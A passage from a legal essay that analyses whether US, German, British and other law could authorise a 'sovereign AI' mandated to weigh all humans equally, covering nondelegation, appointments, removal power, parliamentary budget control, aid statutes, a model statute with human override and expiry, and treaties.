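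Caputo also suggests making AI systems give reasons, as American agencies must. Courts expect an agency's true reasons, not ones made up afterwards. He thinks researchers may eventually be able to inspect an AI's reasoning better than anyone can inspect an official's. That would help a minister decide whether to overrule the system, but only if the minister has time to read the reasons before the system acts.

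### What Congress may hand over

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation rule Congress may not give it away. Congress may let other bodies work out how to apply a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court introduced this test in 1928, and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for failing it.

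The latest major decision is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telephone companies and use them to subsidise services for people who would otherwise go without. The statute did not cap the contributions. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had handed the FCC its power to tax.

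The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that Congress must make clear the "general policy" an agency has to pursue and the "boundaries" of its power, and that Congress had done both here. The statute named the beneficiaries: people in rural and other expensive areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC could subsidise only services that were affordable, essential and already in wide use. It also had to collect a "sufficient" sum, which the Court took to mean the amount the programme needed and no more.

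Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. The Court contrasted a decision about which grain elevators count as "country" elevators with one that affects the entire national economy. According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, all three main opinions stress this principle, and lower courts may develop it further.

### Is "weigh all humans equally" an intelligible principle?

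The instruction is very clear about how to rank options. Anyone with the figures from the test case can work out that it selects Y. The Court has accepted a less clear standard, that prices be "fair and equitable". The instruction also identifies the beneficiaries, since it includes everyone.

A system instructed only to weigh everyone equally has no limits on what it may do. The FCC could pay for telephone lines but not for hospitals, whereas this system could run hospitals, resettle a city or depose a foreign government if its calculations favoured doing so. In the FCC case, the justices discussed an imaginary statute that let the agency collect up to $5 trillion. The majority thought that cap would restrain nobody, although it was precise. Equal weights have the same weakness, because they fix how much each person counts but leave the system's powers open. A citizens' floor would not help,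 since a system could respect it and still depose a foreign government.

Courts and the public must also be able to tell whether an agency has obeyed the statute, so Congress would have to define welfare. The definition would have to rule out valuing lives by people's incomes, which the American carbon estimates partly did.

Congress would be more likely to pass the test if it narrowed the task. Suppose it gave an agency $20 billion a year for vaccines, clean water and malaria control, and told it to measure results in years of healthy life, counting each year equally wherever the person lived. That law would very probably pass. Equal weighting is therefore a good enough principle for choosing projects within a limited programme, but it is probably not enough as the only instruction to a superintelligence.

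Officials could not justify a broad mandate with a vaguer phrase such as "public interest." In the FCC case, the Court repeated that the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the regulatory statute it appears in, and does not mean the general welfare of the public. An agency that Congress created to improve telephone service could not read it as permission to work for the benefit of the whole world.

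### Companies and other outsiders

Even with a clear principle, Congress and its agencies may not let private parties govern without supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal companies only proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that agencies may usually delegate decisions to their own staff, but need clear permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders.

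In the FCC case, the outsider was a private non-profit company that forecast the costs of the telephone subsidies. Critics said the FCC rubber-stamped its figures. The Supreme Court found it sufficient that the forecasts could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

Read literally, that rule would protect a minister who approved every recommendation from an advisory AI without reading it. But the company only estimated costs under rules the FCC had written and was not allowed to make policy, so a court could easily refuse to extend the rule to a system that chose between options.

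The best comparison for a system that acts first and answers to officials later is a dispute over horse racing. Congress let a private authority investigate doping and punish offenders, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes how two appeals courts disagreed about whether this gave the FTC enough control. The Fifth Circuit said it did not, because penalties normally took effect at once and people might settle before the FTC looked at their case. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the whole scheme, partly because the FTC could write rules that made the authority ask permission first. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026.

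Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a right to reverse the system's decisions would not be enough if foreign hospitals had already closed. The Sixth Circuit might accept the system as long as officials could require it to wait for approval. Neither court's reasoning would help a company that ran a sovereign AI, because no official could reverse the AI's decisions or require it to wait.

A government could avoid the rules on delegating power to private parties by owning the system. The Supreme Court treats the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government because politicians created it, control its board, define its mission and supervise its budget. But the Constitution regulates who may exercise a government body's powers.

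### Can a machine hold an office?

Under the Appointments Clause, the president nominates the most senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a more senior officer supervises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, an officer is somebody who holds a continuing position and exercises "significant authority". Such authority includes making rules, enforcing the law and deciding certain disputes.

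An AI system that decided for years how to use a large part of the nation's resources would exercise significant authority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2007 that a continuing position with a share of the government's sovereign power is an office "however labeled", and that whoever holds it needs a proper appointment. Congress could not, for instance, avoid the Appointments Clause by hiring a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and claiming that no office of attorney general existed.

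A more recent opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel (2025) describes an officer as "an individual", which software is not. The more sensible conclusion is that a machine cannot be an officer and therefore may not hold an officer's power. One might instead argue that the Clause does not apply to software, but then the president would need the Senate's consent to put a person in charge of foreign aid and would not need it to put a far more powerful machine in charge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never decided what happens when somebody uses such power without holding a lawful office. Litigation over Elon Musk's role in cutting federal agencies raised that question and was ongoing in May 2026.

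Officials who use an AI but keep control of its decisions have a good defence. Gelblum argues in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* that people who act only as agents of a properly appointed officer hold no constitutional office themselves. By analogy, an AI could do a great deal of work for a cabinet secretary who could correct it. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges who were only inferior officers could not issue final decisions that no senior officer could review, so it gave the head of the patent office power to review them. It is hard to see why a machine that chooses whom the state will help would not need the same supervision.

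All these rules assume that human beings run the government. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey or break it. He thinks this will unsettle theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins, and that humans and AI agents may reshape the law together. That may well happen, but officials who want to launch a system now need authority under current law, and a legal order that the system might later help create cannot give it to them.

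### The president's power to dismiss

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made independent government bodies much harder to create. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices sided with him and overruled a 1935 precedent. They held that the president must be able to dismiss at will those who exercise executive power on his behalf.

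The majority relied on James Madison, who told the first Congress that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. A sovereign AI would break this chain. The president could not dismiss it, and voters could not change its policies by electing a different president.

The Court did not fully define executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises such power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. That description might not cover a system that only designed vaccines, but it would almost certainly cover one that ran power grids or enforced rules abroad. Such a system would also intrude on the president's role in foreign affairs.

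A system that obeys the president avoids this problem, but *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) warns that AI could let a president apply their preferences to decisions throughout the government, which no president has had enough loyal staff to do. A president who can redirect the system at any time could make it favour Americans even if Congress had ordered it to weigh everyone's interests equally, and perhaps nobody would have standing to sue.

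### Germany's chain of legitimation

German law also has a chain between voters and officials, but it runs through parliament. Article 20 of the Basic Law states that all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to require an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to everyone who exercises state power. Part of the chain is appointment. Voters elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag elects the chancellor, the chancellor selects the ministers, and they or their subordinates appoint officials. The rest is control over what officials do. Officials apply parliament's statutes and follow the instructions of a minister, who answers to parliament.

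In Article 20 of Germany's Basic Law, "the people" means the German people. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court therefore struck down a Schleswig-Holstein law that let some foreign residents vote in local elections. But Article 20 concerns where public power comes from, not who may benefit from it, so it does not bar German officials from giving foreigners equal weight. A German official who pays for a clinic in Kenya uses power that came from German voters, even if every patient is Kenyan.

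The chain is a bigger obstacle to the machine. A minister could install an AI system much as ministers appoint officials, and a detailed statute could tell the system what to do. But nobody would control its later conduct if nobody could give it new instructions. In 1995 the Court reviewed another Schleswig-Holstein law, which gave staff representatives a large say in running public authorities. It held that somebody answerable to parliament must have the last word on decisions that matter to the performance of public duties.

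The Court has been more flexible about some public bodies, such as water boards in which the people affected manage limited tasks under state supervision. A worldwide AI differs from these bodies because its task is not limited and most of the people it affects would have no part in managing it.

### Lisbon and the euro rescue

In its Lisbon judgment of 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify a treaty that gave the European Union more powers, but it required the Bundestag to keep enough important decisions for elections to matter. It mentioned criminal law, the use of police and military force, taxes and spending, social policy, and matters such as education and religion. It also ruled that Germany could not give the EU the power to extend its own powers.

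The judges derived these limits from the right to vote in Article 38, because a vote means little if the elected parliament has nothing important left to decide. Since each voter holds this right, Germans can bring this complaint without showing that they have lost money. US federal courts would probably turn away a taxpayer with the same complaint.

A sovereign AI could conflict with the Lisbon judgment in two ways. It might take over most of the decisions on the Court's list, and it would decide for itself how far to go in pursuing its goal. An AI that only drafted a budget for the Bundestag to debate would do neither.

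The Court applied similar reasoning to public money during the euro crisis, when Germany guaranteed loans to other countries. In 2011 it held that the Bundestag may not hand its responsibility for the budget to others through vague authorisations, or accept mechanisms that could impose incalculable burdens without its consent. The Bundestag must itself approve each large expenditure of this kind. In 2012 the Court let Germany join a permanent rescue fund on condition that Germany's liability could not exceed about €190 billion without German agreement, and that secrecy rules did not prevent the Bundestag from being informed.

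Earlier that year the Court had also ruled on a panel of nine Bundestag members that was to take urgent rescue decisions in secret. It held that the panel shut the other members out of their budget responsibilities and could act alone only on certain bond purchases, where secrecy was essential. Since the Court did not let nine elected politicians take most of these decisions for the other 600 or so members, it is very unlikely to let an unelected machine take them.

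The 3 units of tax for the AI programme in the test case are therefore acceptable if the Bundestag votes for them and can refuse the next instalment. A mandate to keep spending as long as the world's total welfare rises would be an incalculable burden unless the Bundestag capped the spending.

### What Article 79(3) protects

The Bundestag could not solve these problems simply by amending the constitution. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and makes fundamental rights binding on the state. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state whose government must obey the law. The clause also protects the division of the country into states and the states' basic role in making federal laws.

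An amendment that let an AI irreversibly take over the Bundestag's main decisions would therefore probably be unconstitutional, even if every member voted for it. This objection would not apply to an amendment that let ministers use AI while parliament kept control.

Human dignity also limits how any system may weigh lives against each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, partly because the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. A system that weighed everyone equally and added up the results would shoot down a plane with 200 people aboard to save 2,000. German law would forbid this, whether or not the people involved were German.

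### A system devoted only to citizens

If officials switched the sovereign AI's goal from equal weighting to "citizens first with limits", it would now choose option X. But an instruction to promote Americans' welfare would still set no clear boundaries on the system's power. Nobody could review its decisions, the president could not dismiss it, and the Bundestag could not take back the powers it had given away. The rules requiring these safeguards protect people's control over their government, and people would lose that control whether the system gave them much or little.

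The German budget cases are a partial exception. Equal weighting without a floor could keep costing taxpayers money for other people's benefit, much like the Court's worry about guarantees for other countries' debts. Putting citizens first or capping spending would reduce that worry. Otherwise, a critic who objects to a humanity-wide sovereign on these grounds has to object to a patriotic one as well.

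### The example of central banks and courts

Supporters of a sovereign AI can reply that democracies already keep some decisions from politicians. Central banks set interest rates without asking ministers, because politicians facing an election may prefer cheap loans now to stable prices later. Judges can rule against the government that appointed them. If voters may limit their own power in these ways, perhaps they may also protect a promise to the rest of the world from a future selfish majority.

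German law accepts the argument for central banks, within limits. The Basic Law allows the European Central Bank to be independent but commits it chiefly to price stability. In 1993 the Constitutional Court treated this independence as a narrow exception to the democratic principle, justified by experience with central banking. In 2020 it objected to a large bond-buying programme because the bank had not shown that it had properly weighed the effects on savers, house prices and the wider economy. The more a central bank's choices affect general economic policy, the less its independence protects it. An AI that weighed every human interest would constantly be making general policy, so similar independence would protect it less.

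Courts have a broader reach, and a constitutional court can overrule parliament. But courts wait for somebody to bring a case, depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and get new judges over time. Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will", only judgment. A sovereign AI would start its own projects and carry them out itself.

Germany's eternity clause may be the best example for the AI's supporters, because the country's founders used it to bind every later parliament to democracy and dignity. Supporters could argue that a state may bind its successors to equal concern for all humans in the same way. But the clause mainly stops one majority from taking the power to choose away from the next. Later parliaments can still decide taxes, foreign aid and almost everything else, whereas a sovereign AI would make many of those choices for them.

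In the United States, the answer depends on an exception the Supreme Court made the same day it decided *Slaughter*. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court voted five to four to keep her in office while her case continued. The Court upheld the rule that presidents may dismiss governors only for cause, and held that Cook should have received notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

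The majority relied on history. The first Congress had created a national bank whose directors did not answer to the president, and a second bank followed. In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. The question is fair, but a narrower exception gives less support for handing decisions to a machine, which has no eighteenth-century model.

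Even the Federal Reserve is much easier to control than a sovereign AI. Its governors serve 14-year terms, presidents choose their successors with the Senate's consent, and Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve Act. The First and Second Banks of the United States had 20-year charters. Congress declined to renew the first in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the second in 1832. A legislature that wanted to protect an AI's mandate from day-to-day politics could similarly let the system's authority expire unless a later legislature renewed it. This would work only if the system stopped when its authority expired.

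## What could a statute or a constitutional amendment authorise?

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have all given their AI programmes national purposes. Although the wording does not plainly forbid helping people abroad, it does not clearly permit officials to weigh everyone's interests equally, and a new law could give that permission. Several countries already have laws that direct officials to consider the rest of the world, though some of these laws have had very little effect.

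### What AI programmes are for now

Congress created a National AI Initiative in a law dated 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) lists four purposes: to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research, to lead the world in trustworthy AI, to prepare the American workforce for the technology, and to coordinate research by civilian, military and intelligence agencies. The initiative may support cooperation with "strategic allies". It organises research and training but does not specify whom a finished system should serve.

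Executive orders have been more explicit. The January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) makes "global AI dominance" US policy, with the aims of "human flourishing", a competitive economy and national security. An official could read "human flourishing" generously, as including people outside the US. A critic could reply that the same order promises a brighter future for "all Americans".

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project. The order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science, using federal data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. The aim is to harness the revolution in computing "for the benefit of our Nation" and to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment". Officials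 may seek international scientific collaboration, but they choose problems for their national importance. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced nearly 300 projects across all 50 states.

Later documents are no more outward-looking. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". An order from June 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), promises an "America First cybersecurity effort". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September order renaming the technology left its legal definition unchanged but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, promises technological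 achievement "for the American people".

British law leaves slightly more room for benefiting foreigners. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI safety research among other things, must by statute consider the benefit of its work to the United Kingdom. That benefit can come from improving the quality of life in the United Kingdom "and elsewhere". Foreigners may therefore share in the benefit, but a benefit to them alone doesn't count. China's 2017 national AI plan aims to gain a first-mover advantage and make the country a world power in science and technology.

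The American orders have limited legal force, because they depend on Congress for powers and money and create no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If an Energy Department official told the Genesis platform to pursue option Y, the president could dismiss the official for ignoring the order, but no taxpayer could sue under it. A statute would matter more, because judges consider a law's purpose when interpreting the powers it gives. In December 2025 a member of the House introduced a bill to give the Genesis order the force of law (U.S. Congress, 2025). If it passed, a later president who wanted the platform to serve everyone equally would need Congress to change the purpose.

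Congress has made benefiting humanity a statutory aim before. The 1958 law that created NASA declared that American activities in space should be "for the benefit of all mankind". It also aimed to keep the United States a leader in space and justified the programme by the country's own welfare and security. Congress gave no rule for conflicts between these aims, so NASA could race the Soviet Union to the Moon and say it was serving both humanity and the United States.

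### Britain's aid laws

British ministers need Parliament's authority for the purposes on which they spend public money, according to the Law Library of Congress's account of British aid. The *International Development Act 2002* authorises a minister to give development assistance if satisfied that the assistance is "likely to contribute to a reduction in poverty". Reducing poverty must therefore be the aim, according to the official notes to the *International Development (Gender Equality) Act 2014*, which amended the 2002 Act. Courts can enforce the 2002 Act's limits as they enforced those of the 1980 statute it replaced, which ministers had breached by funding the Pergau Dam.

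A minister could use this power to fund option Y if the 60 units abroad came from reducing poverty, because the *International Development Act 2002* sets no minimum benefit for British citizens. But the minister could not fund gains for comfortable people in Norway, so the power falls well short of equal weighting. Under the Act, which is Britain's main aid law, ministers may also help British overseas territories such as Montserrat even if the money would not reduce poverty, an exception that does not extend to other people abroad.

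The 2002 Act permits aid but does not require it. The *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the government to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid each year. If the government misses the target, a minister must explain why in a statement to Parliament. Section 3 makes that statement "the only means of securing accountability" and provides that missing the target does not make anything unlawful.

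Britain first reached 0.7 percent in 2013 and met the target until 2020. The government then cut aid to 0.5 percent, citing the cost of the pandemic. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a further cut to 0.3 percent to pay for defence. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, notes that this would be the lowest level since 1999 and asks whether the Act allows ministers to plan a breach in advance. It is a good question, because Parliament probably had bad years in mind when it asked ministers to explain a miss. But under section 3, a court can do almost nothing about a planned breach.

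The Act may still have made cuts slower and more embarrassing. It did little to control how ministers spent the money, because international rules let governments count some of the cost of housing refugees at home as aid. In 2023 those costs took up more than a quarter of the British aid budget. If a legislature told officials to spend a fixed share of an AI system's computing time "for humanity", they could meet the target in similar ways, so it would be safer to measure how much people's lives improve.

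### Global duties in Wales and Switzerland

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 covers nearly everything that Welsh public bodies do. They must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. One goal is "a globally responsible Wales", meaning a nation that takes account of whether anything it does to improve its own well-being may also contribute positively to global well-being.

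A commissioner monitors public bodies and makes recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The courts have shown less interest in enforcing the Act. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure rely on it, calling its duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Act's best-known success, also on a domestic matter, came that year, when the Welsh government dropped a plan for a new motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. An official who thought carefully about global well-being and then chose option X, which gives foreigners nothing, would probably have complied with the global goal.

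Article 54 of the Swiss constitution requires the federal government to protect the country's independence and welfare and, in particular, to help relieve "need and poverty in the world" and promote human rights, democracy, peace and the conservation of natural resources. These are real duties, but the article sets no amount of aid and doesn't rank the world's needs against Swiss welfare. Swiss courts cannot set aside a federal statute for breaching the constitution, so parliament and the voters mostly decide what the duties require.

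Article 54 appears to have changed little. Switzerland already had an aid statute in 1976, more than twenty years before voters approved the present constitution. In December 2024 parliament cut 110 million francs from the 2025 budget for international cooperation while giving the army more. Article 54 did not prevent the cut, although supporters of aid could at least argue that the country had a duty to provide some.

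### Preambles in Japan, Germany and China

The preamble to Japan's 1946 constitution recognises that all the world's peoples have the right to live in peace, "free from fear and want". It adds that no nation is responsible to itself alone. In 2003 Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi quoted the preamble to justify sending troops to help rebuild Iraq. Opponents of the mission also relied on it. In 2008 the Nagoya High Court agreed with them that courts could sometimes enforce the right to live in peace, and it found part of the air force's work in Iraq unconstitutional. It still rejected the claims because the mission had not violated the claimants' own rights. Both sides could use the preamble because it does not specify what helping other peoples involves.

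A constitution's preamble can bind officials. Until 1990, the preamble to Germany's Basic Law called on the German people to complete the country's unity. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this wording legally obliged West German governments to keep reunification as a goal, but left them to decide how to pursue it. By the same reasoning, a preamble that committed Germany to the equal welfare of all humans might stop a chancellor from openly abandoning that aim, but it would give the chancellor little help in choosing between two policies.

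In 2018, China added a phrase about building "a community with a shared future" for humanity, already one of President Xi Jinping's main foreign policy slogans, to its constitution's preamble. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 repeats the phrase alongside China's sovereignty, security and development interests. Chinese courts cannot strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which the Communist Party controls, supervises the constitution's enforcement. Chinese diplomats can cite both texts, but foreigners cannot use the phrase to claim anything from the Chinese state.

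### A statute for the test case

None of these laws has a rule for what officials should do when citizens' interests conflict with everyone else's. A statute for the AI programme in the test case would need one, along with safeguards that meet the constitutional objections to handing decisions to a machine. It might have seven clauses:

1. Purpose: The programme shall improve the welfare of all living people. The legislature finds that this also serves the nation's own welfare.
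2. Weighting: The programme shall count an equal gain or loss equally, whoever receives it, and measure it in years of healthy life. It may work only on vaccines, clean water, medical care and crops. It may not deliberately kill people or violate their basic rights.
3. Floor: The programme shall reject any option that would probably leave citizens, as a group, worse off than they would be without the programme, after tax.
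4. Money: The programme may spend up to a fixed sum each year on this purpose, at home and abroad.
5. Override: No option takes effect until a named minister approves it. The minister may stop it at any time.
6. Review: An independent auditor shall publish the results each year, with separate figures for citizens and everyone else.
7. Expiry: The programme's authority ends after five years unless the legislature renews it, and the system must then stop.

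In the test case, these clauses lead to option Z. A legislature that wanted strict equal weighting, and therefore option Y, could leave out clause 3.

The floor is hard to draft because it could apply to each project separately or to the programme as a whole. Suppose one project leaves citizens 1 unit worse off and everyone else 50 units better off, while a second gives citizens 3 units and everyone else 5. If the floor applies to each project, the system must refuse the first. If it applies to the programme, the system can carry out both, because citizens still gain 2 units overall. That is 1 unit less than they would gain from the second project alone, but everyone else gains 55 units instead of 5.

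People pay the tax before they see any benefit, so an auditor who checked the floor at the end of the first year might find citizens 3 units down under every option, even X. It would make more sense to check the expected result over the whole five years.

The legislature must also decide how much risk citizens should bear. An option that gives them a 70 percent chance of gaining 4 units and a 30 percent chance of losing 6 has an average gain of 1, which satisfies a floor based on averages. It would fail a stricter floor that required a 90 percent chance of no loss.

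Finally, citizens pay in money but clause 2 measures healthy life, so officials need an exchange rate between the two. British Treasury guidance values a year of full health at about £70,000. At that rate, a programme that cost British taxpayers £7 billion would have to give British citizens 100,000 healthy years to meet the floor. At £35,000, it would have to give them 200,000. Whoever sets the exchange rate therefore has considerable control over how much the system can do for people abroad.

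Ordinary laws in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom could include the purpose, the floor and the expiry date without much difficulty. The other four clauses need some adjustment:

| Clause | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Needs the list of permitted tasks, so that Congress sets boundaries | Needs the ban on deliberate killing, because of human dignity | No legal limit on Parliament's choice |
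| Money | Congress usually votes the sums each year in a separate law | The budget law can hold the money but not the weighting rule | Parliament approves the sums each year |
| Override | Needed, but the president may dismiss the minister at will | Needed, and the minister must answer to the Bundestag | Optional, though Parliament would surely want it |
| Review | Congress can make the minister report and wait | The Bundestag can require its own approval | Parliament can require its own approval |

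The entry on Germany's budget comes from Article 110 of the Basic Law, which keeps unrelated rules out of the budget statute, so the Bundestag would need one law for the programme and another for its funding. The American entry on review comes from *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive branch decision. Congress could still make the minister wait 60 days before approving a large project, and could pass a law against the project in that time, but the president could veto that law.

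A minister can use the override to keep refusing option Z until the system offers option X. To prevent this, the statute could let the minister stop any option on safety grounds but not replace it with one that clause 2 ranks lower. In the United States, the president could still dismiss a minister who approved Z. The successor would have to follow the same ranking, but an empty post might be enough for a president who only wanted delay.

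The legislature would also have to decide who can sue over a breach. British judges could review breaches if Parliament did not include a provision like section 3 of the 2015 Act. The Bundestag can make exceptions to the German rule that claimants must assert a right of their own, and it has long let recognised environmental groups sue to protect nature. It could do the same for groups that represent people abroad. Congress has less freedom, because it cannot waive the federal courts' requirement of a concrete injury. A clinic with a signed contract might meet that requirement, but the patients it hoped to treat probably would not.

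### Could a later legislature repeal it?

A legislature can normally repeal whatever an earlier one passed. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." The rule is democratic, because voters who elect a new legislature expect it to be able to change the law. If the first legislature to fund a superintelligence could permanently set its goal, later voters would have less power than earlier ones.

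A rule that a British AI statute can be changed only by a two-thirds vote would be easy to avoid, because Parliament could override it with a new Act passed by simple majority. In 2011 Parliament passed a law under which the House of Commons could call an early election only by a two-thirds vote or after a vote of no confidence. In autumn 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, failed three times to get two-thirds. Parliament then set the election date in a short Act that needed only a simple majority, and three years later it repealed the whole 2011 law. English judges do treat a few important laws, such as the Human Rights Act, as "constitutional statutes" that Parliament can repeal only in clear words, but that status would protect the mandate only from accidental repeal.

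Repeal is harder in the United States, where it needs the approval of both chambers, the president's signature and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But opponents could leave the statute's weighting rule in place and refuse to fund the programme. British ministers abandoned the 0.7 percent target without repealing it.

Repeal also works only for the future. Marshall went on to hold that Georgia could not take back land it had sold under a corrupt law by repealing that law, because "the past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power." He was writing about property, but the remark applies well to a sovereign AI. If a legislature repealed the mandate and the machine continued to follow it, the machine would have no legal authority, but nobody would have a practical remedy. Clauses 5 and 7 make repeal effective by ensuring that humans keep the power to stop the system.

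A government that wanted to make repeal expensive could sign long contracts with hospitals and suppliers abroad. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract after Congress changed the rules for savings banks that had made deals with regulators. Congress could still change the law, but the government had to pay for breaking its promises. Such contracts would protect particular projects but would not protect the rule that everyone counts equally.

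### What would an amendment add?

The model statute does not need a constitutional amendment in any of the three countries. An amendment would mainly make the mandate last longer, since a bare majority could no longer remove it. In the United States, it could also authorise what a statute cannot, such as an independent board whose members supervise the system and whom the president could not dismiss.

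An amendment would not guarantee money or enforcement, as Switzerland's experience with Article 54 suggests, and it could later be repealed. The US Eighteenth Amendment banned the trade in alcohol in 1919, and the Twenty-first repealed it in 1933.

Under Article V of the US Constitution, an amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then the approval of three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50. Two-thirds of the states can also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened. The president has no formal role. Thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 percent of the country's people.

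An amendment can pass quickly when nearly everyone agrees. In 1971 the states took about 100 days to ratify the one that lowered the voting age to 18. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would ban discrimination by sex, is a better guide to a disputed proposal. Congress approved it in 1972, but the thirty-eighth state did not ratify it until 2020, long after the deadline, and the government has not recognised it as part of the Constitution. An amendment that told Americans to count foreigners equally would surely face stronger opposition. One with a citizens' floor would be easier to defend, because supporters could promise that Americans as a group would not lose.

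Germany has amended its constitution, the Basic Law, far more often, more than 60 times since 1949. Article 79 requires the votes of two-thirds of the Bundestag's members, currently 420 of 630, and two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes, 46 of 69, but no referendum. An amendment must expressly change the text of the Basic Law and may not affect the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

In March 2025 both chambers of Germany's parliament approved a major constitutional amendment within four days of each other. They acted just before a newly elected Bundestag met, because opponents would have had enough seats there to block it. The amendment loosened the limit on government borrowing, chiefly for defence but also for aid to states attacked in violation of international law. German politicians were therefore willing to change their constitution partly for the sake of people abroad, although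 they were thinking mainly of Ukraine, whose defence matters to Germany's own security.

A German amendment could make the welfare of all humans a "state objective", a goal that binds public bodies but gives individuals no right to sue. Article 20a did this for the environment in 1994. The Constitutional Court relied on that article in its 2021 climate ruling, after critics had for years dismissed it as largely symbolic. A humanity clause might develop similarly, with courts gradually deciding what it required. Supporters could welcome this, but voters could hardly know in advance how much they were agreeing to.

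Britain has no special procedure for constitutional change. An Act that ordered equal weighting would need a simple majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords could usually delay it by only about a year. Parliament could hold a referendum first, as it did in 2011, when voters rejected a proposed change to the voting system. A yes vote would give the Act political weight, but a later Parliament could still repeal it by a simple majority.

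## Would a treaty supply the missing authority?

A treaty would give a government obligations to other states as well as to its own voters, and those states could complain if its AI system stopped weighing everyone equally. But a treaty mainly creates duties between states. Officials usually need a domestic law before they can carry it out and a legislature's permission before they can spend money on it. A treaty also can't free them from their own constitution.

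### From treaty to law in the United States

The US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways. One is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve as they would an ordinary law. This would suit an AI programme, because a single Act could approve the agreement, state the system's purpose and list its permitted tasks.

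The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Senators could agree to equal weighting on condition that the United States keeps a citizens' floor. The other parties would have to accept this change, and they would probably ask for floors of their own.

Even a ratified treaty may not give officials the legal authority to carry it out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply with the ruling, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that it was not enforceable in American courts without an Act of Congress, and that the president could not make it enforceable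 on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August. A president who had a treaty on equal weighting but no law to implement it could likewise lack the authority to enforce it.

Congress must always vote separately on any money a treaty requires. A judge wrote in 1925 that earlier treaties had been "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury" until Congress acted. People have long disputed whether Congress has a duty to provide the money. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had to fund a treaty with Britain, and James Madison replied that this would make the House a mere instrument of another department. The House approved the money by 51 to 48, and no court has settled the question since.

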